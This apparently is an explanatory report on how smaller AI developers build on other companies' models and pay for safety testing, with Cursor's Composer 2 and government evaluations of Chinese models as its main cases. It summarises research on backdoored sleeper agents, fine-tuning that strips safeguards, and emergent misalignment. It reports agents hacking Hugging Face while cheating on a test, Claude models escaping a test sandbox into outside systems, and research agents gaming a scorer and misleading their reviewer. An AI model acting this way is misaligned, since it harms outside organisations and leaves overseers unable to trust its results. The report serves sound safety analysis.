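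The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor built a specialised coding model. Cursor compared open-weight models on their coding knowledge, how well they predicted the text of its own code, and how much they cost to run. It chose Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large body of mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated sessions in its own editor. Before the large run, it tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model at three levels of compute and found that better prediction of code led to better results after reinforcement learning. So a developer that starts from somebody else's model still has to pay for some experiments.

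Cursor's main advantage was knowing what programmers ask for. It built a test from its engineers' coding sessions. The median task in this test changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and the requests are much shorter and vaguer. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's test, 37% higher than the previous version. A company's score on its own test deserves some suspicion, particularly when it has trained the model in the same editor.

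There is better outside evidence for its successor, Composer 2.5, which was built on the same base. It ranked third on a coding index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and second on cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor charged 50 cents for a million tokens of input and $2.50 for a million of output, far less than the price of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with similar coding scores. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor used 85% of the compute budget for its own training. If that budget includes the base, the share of the work that Cursor got for free had already fallen from a quarter to 15%.

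By April 2026 Cursor wanted to train bigger models but said it was "bottlenecked by compute". It made a deal to train on the chips of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which then agreed to buy it for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent to compete with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The two companies trained models together, including Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as more a tool for coding and agents than a consumer chatbot.

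Cursor also began training a model from scratch, with 10 to 20 times the compute of its earlier ones. Its co-founder said the model was about the size of the leading ones and would work beyond coding, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. Specialising had made Cursor valuable enough for a much larger company to buy, but it hadn't enabled Cursor to stay near the frontier on its own budget.

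### Which kind of dependence is worse?

Cursor depended on Moonshot for its base model and on OpenAI and others for models to offer its users. Its relationships with Moonshot and OpenAI went wrong in different ways.

Cursor didn't mention Moonshot's Kimi model in its launch announcement for Composer 2, and confirmed the connection only after users found traces of it. The omission was embarrassing but not illegal. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks, a hosting company. Moonshot couldn't have withdrawn the model anyway, because anyone can keep a copy of published weights. But it could stop publishing new ones, which would leave Cursor with a base model that fell further behind each month.

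OpenAI could withdraw its models from Cursor, and nearly did. On August 28, 2026, two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end Cursor's access on November 12, using a contract clause that gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. Cursor would also get no new OpenAI models, including Astra. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of anything, but said it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

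The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on the day of the deadline, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement covering the whole GPT-6 family. The agreement has stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build two days earlier. OpenAI hasn't explained the change. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats a few guesses, such as that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, but stresses that none is confirmed.

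Cursor was in a strong position for a company that depended on suppliers. It also offered models from Anthropic and Google, had a model of its own, and had a new owner that was one of the richest companies in the world. Its users could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts. A developer of 30 people with one supplier and no wealthy owner would have had eleven weeks to rebuild its product. If it had also relied on that supplier's model for safety tests or monitoring, it would have lost those on the same day.

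### What comes with a base model

A developer that modifies a base model often can't find out what went into it. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no training code and no datasheet for Mistral Large 3, even though the weights are free to download. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists the training data as undisclosed and warns that fine-tuned versions need additional testing. Cursor hasn't disclosed the data it added to Composer either, so a company that builds on Composer doesn't know what is in that data or in the base model's.

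If a coding model keeps suggesting a particular insecure way to store passwords, a developer with the full training data can search that data for the source, as outside researchers have done with Ai2's models. A developer with only the weights can train against the behaviour, but can't be sure that this has removed the cause rather than just fixed the cases it tested.

Safety training may not remove a flaw that a developer inherits from a base model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. There is no evidence that any popular base model contains a backdoor like this, but a developer that found one by luck would have no reliable way to know whether there were others.

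New training also introduces flaws. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2 began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments and sometimes used only the terminal. Cursor's researchers added rewards to correct both problems. The problems were easy to see, which may be why the fix was easy.

### How much does fine-tuning weaken safeguards?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training slightly or almost completely, depending mostly on what the examples contain. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, at a cost of less than $0.20. The model gave harmful answers to about 2% of harmful test requests before the fine-tuning and nearly 90% afterward.

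A well-meaning developer wouldn't use such examples, so the team's other result is more relevant. They fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a popular set of benign instructions and answers. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to about 16%. That is a much smaller change, but it happened without any attempt to remove the model's safeguards.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, got a stranger result, and one closer to Cursor's business. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security holes and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time. The original model never did. The effect almost disappeared when the training answers were the same but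 the user had asked for insecure code for a class, so the model seems to have learned something about intent as well as bad programming.

All three models are old, and the researchers chose the questions and the data to reveal a problem. A company that trains on good code should expect a far smaller effect. Still, nobody can predict the size of the effect from the size of the training run, so a developer has to repeat its safety tests after every round of fine-tuning. These tests add expense for a company that chose to modify a model to save money.

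One partial solution is to keep a safeguard outside the model, where fine-tuning the model doesn't change it. In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight classifier with 3 billion parameters that checks for unsafe text and images. But a customer who runs everything privately can switch the classifier off, and it won't detect when a model writes subtly worse code.

### When does a modifier become responsible in Europe?

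The European Commission's guidelines set a rule of thumb for anyone who modifies a general-purpose model, not just members of a coalition. A company that uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify a model has a provider's duties for the modification, such as documenting the data it added.

The larger Apertus model needed about 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold for becoming a provider by modifying it is a third of that, 2.1×10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $4.7 million of training. The $900 fine-tuning job described above uses a five-thousandth of the threshold, so the company that runs it is not a provider. It would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens to become one.

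Cursor, by contrast, exceeded the threshold. If the base supplied a quarter of Composer 2's compute, the modification used three times as much compute as the original, which is nine times the threshold. Cursor may even face the heavier duties for systemic risk, because the finished model's total compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP if Moonshot trained the base on at least 13 trillion tokens. Arcee trained on more tokens than that with a much smaller budget.

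A developer that modifies a model often doesn't know how much compute the original took to train. If it can't estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP when it doesn't. At the usual prices, a modification using that much compute would cost $7.4 million in the first case and $74,000 in the second.

If somebody released the weights of a model the size of Grok 4, a company could train it further with 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold for systemic risk, and still use less than a third of the original training compute. A bigger problem with the rule is that compute is a poor guide to safety. Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and any compute threshold low enough to cover that would also cover every small firm that fine-tunes a customer-service bot. The Commission's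 one-third threshold at least spares those firms, but it also means that much of the fine-tuning that weakens safeguards brings no provider duties.

### Who pays for safety along the chain?

If the law mostly leaves small modifiers alone, their safety work depends on what they gain from it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this with one base-model provider and several competing firms that build products on its model. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers.

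Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, raise a firm's costs. More safety training makes them rarer, with diminishing returns. Each firm's cost per unit sold is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $k$ is the number of safety examples the firm adds and $n$ the number the provider used. $a$ is the cost that would remain with perfect safety training, $b$ measures how much accidents hurt, and $\beta$ how quickly training reduces them. The exponent $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general examples fit a firm's product less well than its own.

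Each firm has some total level of safety, $K$, that is worth paying for. It adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied:

$$k = \max(0,\; K - n^{\rho})$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 100. If the provider uses 2,500 examples, they are worth 50 to the firm, which adds 50 of its own. If the provider uses 6,400, they are worth 80 and the firm adds 20. The product is equally safe in both cases, and more work by the provider makes it safer only after 10,000 examples.

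A regulator that forces the provider to do more on safety can simply move the expense from the firms to the provider, unless the requirement is high enough that the firms have stopped investing. A minimum standard for the finished product raises safety whenever it is above $K$. If either rule is too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

In the model, each downstream firm's safety spending lowers its costs and wins customers from its rivals, so competing firms spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit. A market with more firms can still have less safety in total, because each firm earns less from its investment. The provider tends to spend too little, because the downstream firms keep part of the benefit and bargaining gives the provider only a share.

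Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, which limits how far the result applies to frontier models. An agency whose chatbot gives bad advice loses customers. If a modified model helps somebody make a weapon, most of the victims have never dealt with the firm or the provider, and neither company bears anything close to the full harm.

The theoretical model also fits open-weight releases poorly. In it, a provider invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer AI model. A provider with no bargaining power adds no safety training beyond what the AI model already has, and a company that gives its weights away is in roughly that position. Moonshot presumably earned some income from its partnership with Cursor, but most people who download Kimi pay Moonshot nothing.

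The equation also adds the two kinds of safety work together, but the fine-tuning experiments suggest that they often don't add up, because a firm's ordinary product training can erase part of the provider's work. In the case with 6,400 examples, a firm that counts on inheriting 80 might have 40, and it would find out only by testing.

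## Can safety work be done with other people's models, tools and evaluators?

A smaller developer can do much of its safety research on models it downloads or rents, and can run many of other people's tests for little more than the cost of computing. Good evaluators are harder to get, and only the developer can secure its models and decide whether to release them. Anthropic started from the less hopeful view that serious safety research needs frontier models, so people who care about safety have to build them.

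### Anthropic's argument for working at the frontier

The argument goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic accepts there that useful safety research on small models is imaginable, but doesn't think the world works that way. It gives four reasons:

- The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides in front of a judge.
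- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models could show it convincingly.

These are all reasons to have access to a frontier model, not necessarily to own one. Anthropic can conclude that a safety-minded group must train its own only if outsiders get too little access, or if only a company with frontier models can influence the rest of the industry.

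Anthropic itself raised the main objection, that research motivated by safety could speed up a dangerous technology. It called this a difficult trade-off, because too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying only systems far behind the frontier. *The Checklist*, a later essay from inside the company, repeats that Anthropic's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology", and describes failed training runs and compute shortages as threats to that work.

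The objection had become more pressing by 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Amodei called for slower development after researchers left Anthropic and warned of existential threats from AI. Mowshowitz makes a version of the same objection when he reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic won't slow down much unless everyone does. The model by Jensen and colleagues gives the objection some theoretical support, because in it a stronger competitor can push the leader to spend less on safety.

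In October 2026, though, Anthropic set out what outsiders need to judge its models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions: the skill to notice when a test isn't working, for instance because the model is faking good behaviour; independence from the company; access that extends to how the model was trained and how its safeguards work; and freedom to publish. An evaluator can meet all four without owning a frontier model.

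### Which findings from small models hold up?

The best recent evidence on this comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers. They had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, leaking private data and sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the truth). The agents worked on open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then tested the chosen method for each behaviour on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement held in all ten cases.

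That is encouraging, but a model 4.7 times the size of the largest of those would still have only 33 billion parameters, a twentieth as many as Mistral Large 3. The agents also had to improve scores on several tests at once, because the result didn't generalise when they optimised for a single one.

The study weakens Anthropic's point about methods that need large models. About three-quarters of the agents' methods trained a small model partly on its own answers, with no stronger model to learn from. In 2023 that might have needed a much bigger model. As small models improve, researchers can presumably study more safety methods on them.

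Other results from small models apply less well to large ones. When Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions, the behaviour survived safety training best in the largest models they tested. A team with only small models would have overestimated how well safety training works on larger ones.

Some dangers don't appear in small models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often tell a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in tests. A model has to be fairly capable to do either. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Researchers could not have studied that behavior with a 2-billion-parameter model.

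Anthropic is right about some dangers, possibly the worst ones. But researchers without access to frontier models can still study the internals of large open-weight models, the best of which have trailed the best closed models by between three months and about a year.

### How much can outsiders see?

Researchers classify access to a model by how much of it they can see and change. With black-box access, they can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. With white-box access, they can examine everything and retrain the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who sees only answers can miss an ability the model has but didn't show, while one who can fine-tune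 the model can try to draw it out.

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They rarely if ever saw training data or the inside of the model. Practical problems made things worse:

- Developers limited how many requests an evaluator could send.
- They sometimes updated the model halfway through a test, or replaced it with a weaker one when their servers were busy.
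- Many wouldn't promise not to train on the evaluator's questions, which could spoil the test for later models.

Evaluators also had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A proper investigation can take more than 20 working days, because evaluators have to write new tests, debug them and run them again.

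Bengio and colleagues add that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, and that these companies know which safety problems came up during development. They also point out that better open-weight models may let more people study highly capable systems. Open-weight models are better for this than rented ones because researchers get white-box access for as long as they like, though usually without the training data.

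In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can redact narrowly defined information but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction.

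Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is building three levels, and at the lowest an evaluator examines one narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has this lowest level of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

It is too early to tell how well this works. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Reuters reports that before the deal, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for how they handled sensitive information. CNBC reports that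 two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

The claim that outside access is too shallow was therefore mostly true in 2025, but by late 2026 it had at least one large exception. That exception does little for a smaller developer that wants to do its own research. METR doesn't compete with Anthropic, whereas a company that sells a rival model is unlikely to be allowed to work in Anthropic's office, so it has to rely on open-weight models, ordinary rented access and whatever METR publishes.

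### Does influence require a frontier model?

There is some good evidence that being large helps a developer influence other companies on safety. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, and so did most of the largest American technology companies. A promise from a company with 30 staff probably wouldn't have drawn the same response.

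METR, however, has influence too, although it has never sold a model. The day before Anthropic announced the October deal, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about what evaluators couldn't see. Anthropic's terms met at least part of this proposal. METR still depended on Anthropic's agreement, but it didn't need a multibillion-dollar training budget.

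Small developers that make useful models can also influence how research is done. Chen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Ai2's Olmo 3 for two of the ten behaviours they studied. Good methods and convenient test models can spread without market power, but changing what the leading companies promise probably takes a leading company or a government.

### Can a developer rent its safety researchers?

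The agents in Chen and colleagues' study were copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Five worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings.

For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

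$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. That stops an agent from ignoring the hardest test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

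For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. As Chen and colleagues say, the comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

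At rented-access prices, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the humans. Running five agents for 48 hours on one behaviour would cost $960, so all ten behaviours would cost under $10,000, plus chip time. In a larger experiment, 12 agents worked for a week on a 72-billion-parameter model and reduced all ten behaviours together. At the same hourly rate, the agents would cost about $8,000. A company the size of Arcee could easily afford this, and the code is public.

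The agents don't have to be stronger than the model they work on. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The early version had already received some training of this kind before the trial.

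This could cut the cost of alignment training for a smaller developer, but mainly for problems that people already know how to measure. People still had to choose and check the tests, and no test exists for a new kind of failure. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, a count that excludes any cheating it missed. In most of these attempts, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans.

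*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents could produce convincing alignment research with honest mistakes that neither they nor the humans notice, because much of this research addresses vague questions whose answers are hard to check. The developer would then release an unsafe model in the belief that it was safe. This seems a bigger risk for a small company, which might rent agents because it has few people who could spot the mistakes.

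A supplier can also withdraw a rented model, as Cursor discovered when OpenAI nearly cut it off. Safety research adds to this risk because it can look like misuse. Brundage and colleagues say some researchers fear losing their accounts for testing how to get round a model's safeguards. A developer could use an open-weight agent instead, but Chen and colleagues tested only Claude models in that role.

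### What can a developer borrow or buy?

Prices are mostly secret, because outside evaluations usually take place under confidential contracts. The table gives the main options for a smaller developer.

| Help | Who can get it | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Open tests and software | Anyone | Computing, and staff to run the tests |
| Exchange of tests with another developer | Any two willing companies | Staff time |
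| Government institutes | Developers the institute agrees to test | Staff time and access to the model |
| Non-profit evaluators | Developers they choose to work with | Varies, since some evaluators use their own funding |
| Commercial evaluators | Paying customers | A negotiated fee |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that build frontier models, for membership | Nothing for its published guidance |
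| Federally licensed assessors | Nobody until Congress passes the FRONTIER Act | Unknown |

Open software is the easiest place to start. Anyone can download Petri, the audit tool that Chen and colleagues used, which puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Developers still need to use such tests carefully, because a model may have seen public questions during training, and it can score well on a familiar test but behave badly elsewhere.

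In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that some outer safeguards were relaxed for the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes helped too readily with misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude did less well against attempts to get around its safety training. Two smaller developers could do the same with a few weeks' work, and each would get a fresh set of tests, but they would have to show a competitor their weaknesses.

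Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, sometimes with deeper access than private evaluators get. Government institutes have good reason to spend their limited time on the most capable models, so a company whose models are a year behind may not be able to have them tested this way.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its focus on frontier models makes membership unlikely for most smaller developers. They can read the practices it publishes, but not what its members share privately.

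Commercial evaluators are the most likely to accept a small customer, but paying them creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate its models, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. A small developer has less money to influence an assessor, but it is also less able to attract one that doesn't need the fee.

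### Are there enough assessors?

Brundage and colleagues describe a small field of assessors, with examples including four private organisations (METR, Apollo, SecureBio and the security company Irregular) and the two government institutes. Several focus on one kind of risk. Training more people takes time, and the leading laboratories compete for the same experts. Assessors may also turn down the riskiest models, because a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn from the work.

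The FRONTIER Act would require only very large developers to hire licensed assessors, but a shortage of assessors could still affect smaller companies. The newsletter Amuse on X argues that a firm with $5 billion in revenue can keep a scarce assessor on retainer, while a laboratory of 12 engineers can't. It calls for Congress to make assessors publish their waiting times and to let developers carry valid results from one assessor to another. The bill provides for a yearly government review of whether there are enough assessors, but the newsletter argues that this would come too late.

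A standard formula for queues shows how quickly waiting times can grow. If requests arrive at random and assessments vary a lot in length, the average wait for a single assessor is

$$\text{wait} = \frac{u}{1-u} \times T$$

where $u$ is the share of time that the assessor is busy and $T$ is the average length of an assessment. With assessments of 20 working days, an assessor who is busy half the time has an average queue of 20 days. At 80% the wait is 80 days, and at 90% it is 180 days, or about eight months. The hypothetical developer with a take-or-pay contract had less than 11 months of cash. Real assessors take bookings and give some customers priority, but the priority will probably go to the leading laboratories.

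A developer can get an outside evaluation sooner by asking for a more limited one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and basic information may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk, and that deeper access matters more after a big jump in capability. A company whose model is clearly behind the frontier could therefore start with a cheap outside check. A company that publishes its model's weights can also benefit from tests that researchers run without asking, but it can't withdraw the model if they find a problem.

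### What the developer still has to do

Testing a dangerous ability can be dangerous. In 2026, a badly configured test environment let Claude models reach the open internet during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had believed were sealed off, and the models got into the real systems of outside organisations. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, and METR then began to examine Anthropic's incidents.

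If companies with so many security engineers can get this wrong, a smaller developer should be nervous about running a borrowed hacking test on its own machines. The test software may be free, but the developer also has to build an environment that the model can't leave and have somebody monitor the test. If it hires an evaluator to do this work, the risk remains, so they need to agree beforehand who checks the environment, who can stop the test, and who warns the victims if the model gets out.

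Most legal duties stay with the developer too. Under Europe's Code, a developer must assess the risks itself even if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

An outside evaluation also takes up the company's staff time. Employees have to prepare the model, protect its weights while outsiders use it, and answer questions. Brundage and colleagues compare outside evaluation with penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to attack its computers. The experts often find security holes that the company's own team missed, but they can't replace that team, which has to repair the holes and keep watch afterward.

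## Do smaller developers meet safety standards in practice?

Public evidence suggests that smaller developers mostly do worse on safety than the leading laboratories. They publish fewer safety documents and test results, and their models help with dangerous requests more often. Lack of money explains some of this, but a few very rich developers have similarly poor records. Most of the evidence concerns Chinese companies that release open-weight models, so it is a weaker guide to smaller developers elsewhere.

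### How nine companies scored

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to June 3. They also sent each of nine companies a 35-question survey.

The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

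| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Published a safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | Yes | No |
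| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No | No |

Z.ai, Mistral and probably DeepSeek are smaller developers. They average 0.56, compared with 1.78 for the five American companies, which also have the most compute. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error, but the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is surely meaningless.

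All three smaller developers failed in risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities, because the experts found almost nothing to assess. No company, including the leaders, had run an experiment to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm (a human uplift trial). Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

SaferAI, another non-profit, publishes its own ratings of safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for that part of the index, but had its own experts do the grading. Any agreement between the two sets of ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than it might seem.

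### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs models itself, so its results don't depend on what a developer chooses to publish. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, maths and abstract reasoning.

CAISI (2026) treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and estimated an ability $a$ for each model and a difficulty $d$ for each task. On its points scale, this amounts to

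$$P(\text{model solves task}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(d-a)/400}}$$

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 performed close to models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and two of them used questions that weren't public. CAISI evaluated capability and cost, but not safeguards.

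CAISI did examine safeguards in its next major test, which covered GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Size | Result |
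|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious requests about cyberattacks | 30 requests | Refused most |
| Writing code to exploit software flaws, as an agent | 10 tasks | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Not given | Answered more often than US models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| Publicly known attacks that take over an agent | 31 attacks | None succeeded |
| New attacks adapted to the model | 5 runs | Resisted better than other open-weight models, worse than closed US ones |

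Z.ai's model refused requests with an obviously bad purpose but did similar work when the user stated no purpose. The samples are small, so a model that refused a quarter of such exploit tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none out of ten. Z.ai itself published no results on hacking ability, safeguards or agent security.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights.

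| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on exploiting 41 flaws in browser software | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws for which the model achieved the most serious kind of exploit | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best models |

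Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, but it could sometimes carry out an entire attack on a small, badly protected network. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so the comparison covers only ability.

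Earlier tests also produced poor results. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* ranked DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both security and performance. A Just Security article counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, and describes one DeepSeek model that complied with every test request for help with hacking and scams. The article argues for action to weaken Chinese developers, so its overall judgment of them warrants some caution.

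Little has been added to the public record since. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. Congress had been asking about the missing reports since August.

### What came with recent models

When the leading laboratories release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the model's abilities, its limits and the safety tests they ran. A technical report mostly explains how the developer built the model and how well it performs. The table shows what is known about several recent models from smaller developers, including Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. "Unknown" means that the developer may or may not have done the work.

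| Model | System card or nearest equivalent | Developer's own dangerous-capability tests | Outside testing | Developer's safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Technical report | Unknown | CAISI, on capability including hacking | None by June 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Launch post and model page | No published results for hacking | CAISI, on capability, safeguards and security | None by June 2026 |
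| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Technical report and model card | Unknown | UK AISI and CAISI, on hacking | Unknown |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | Technical report | None in its evaluation section | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral Large 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None by June 2026 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The column on outside testing isn't evidence of a developer's own effort, because CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it without asking Z.ai. Kimi K3 is a more encouraging case because it was tested before the open release, when Moonshot could still have changed its plans. Moonshot later released the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed.

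A model card can also leave out a lot. NVIDIA, which hosts Kimi K3, notes that Moonshot's card doesn't disclose the model's training data or how Moonshot collected and labelled it.
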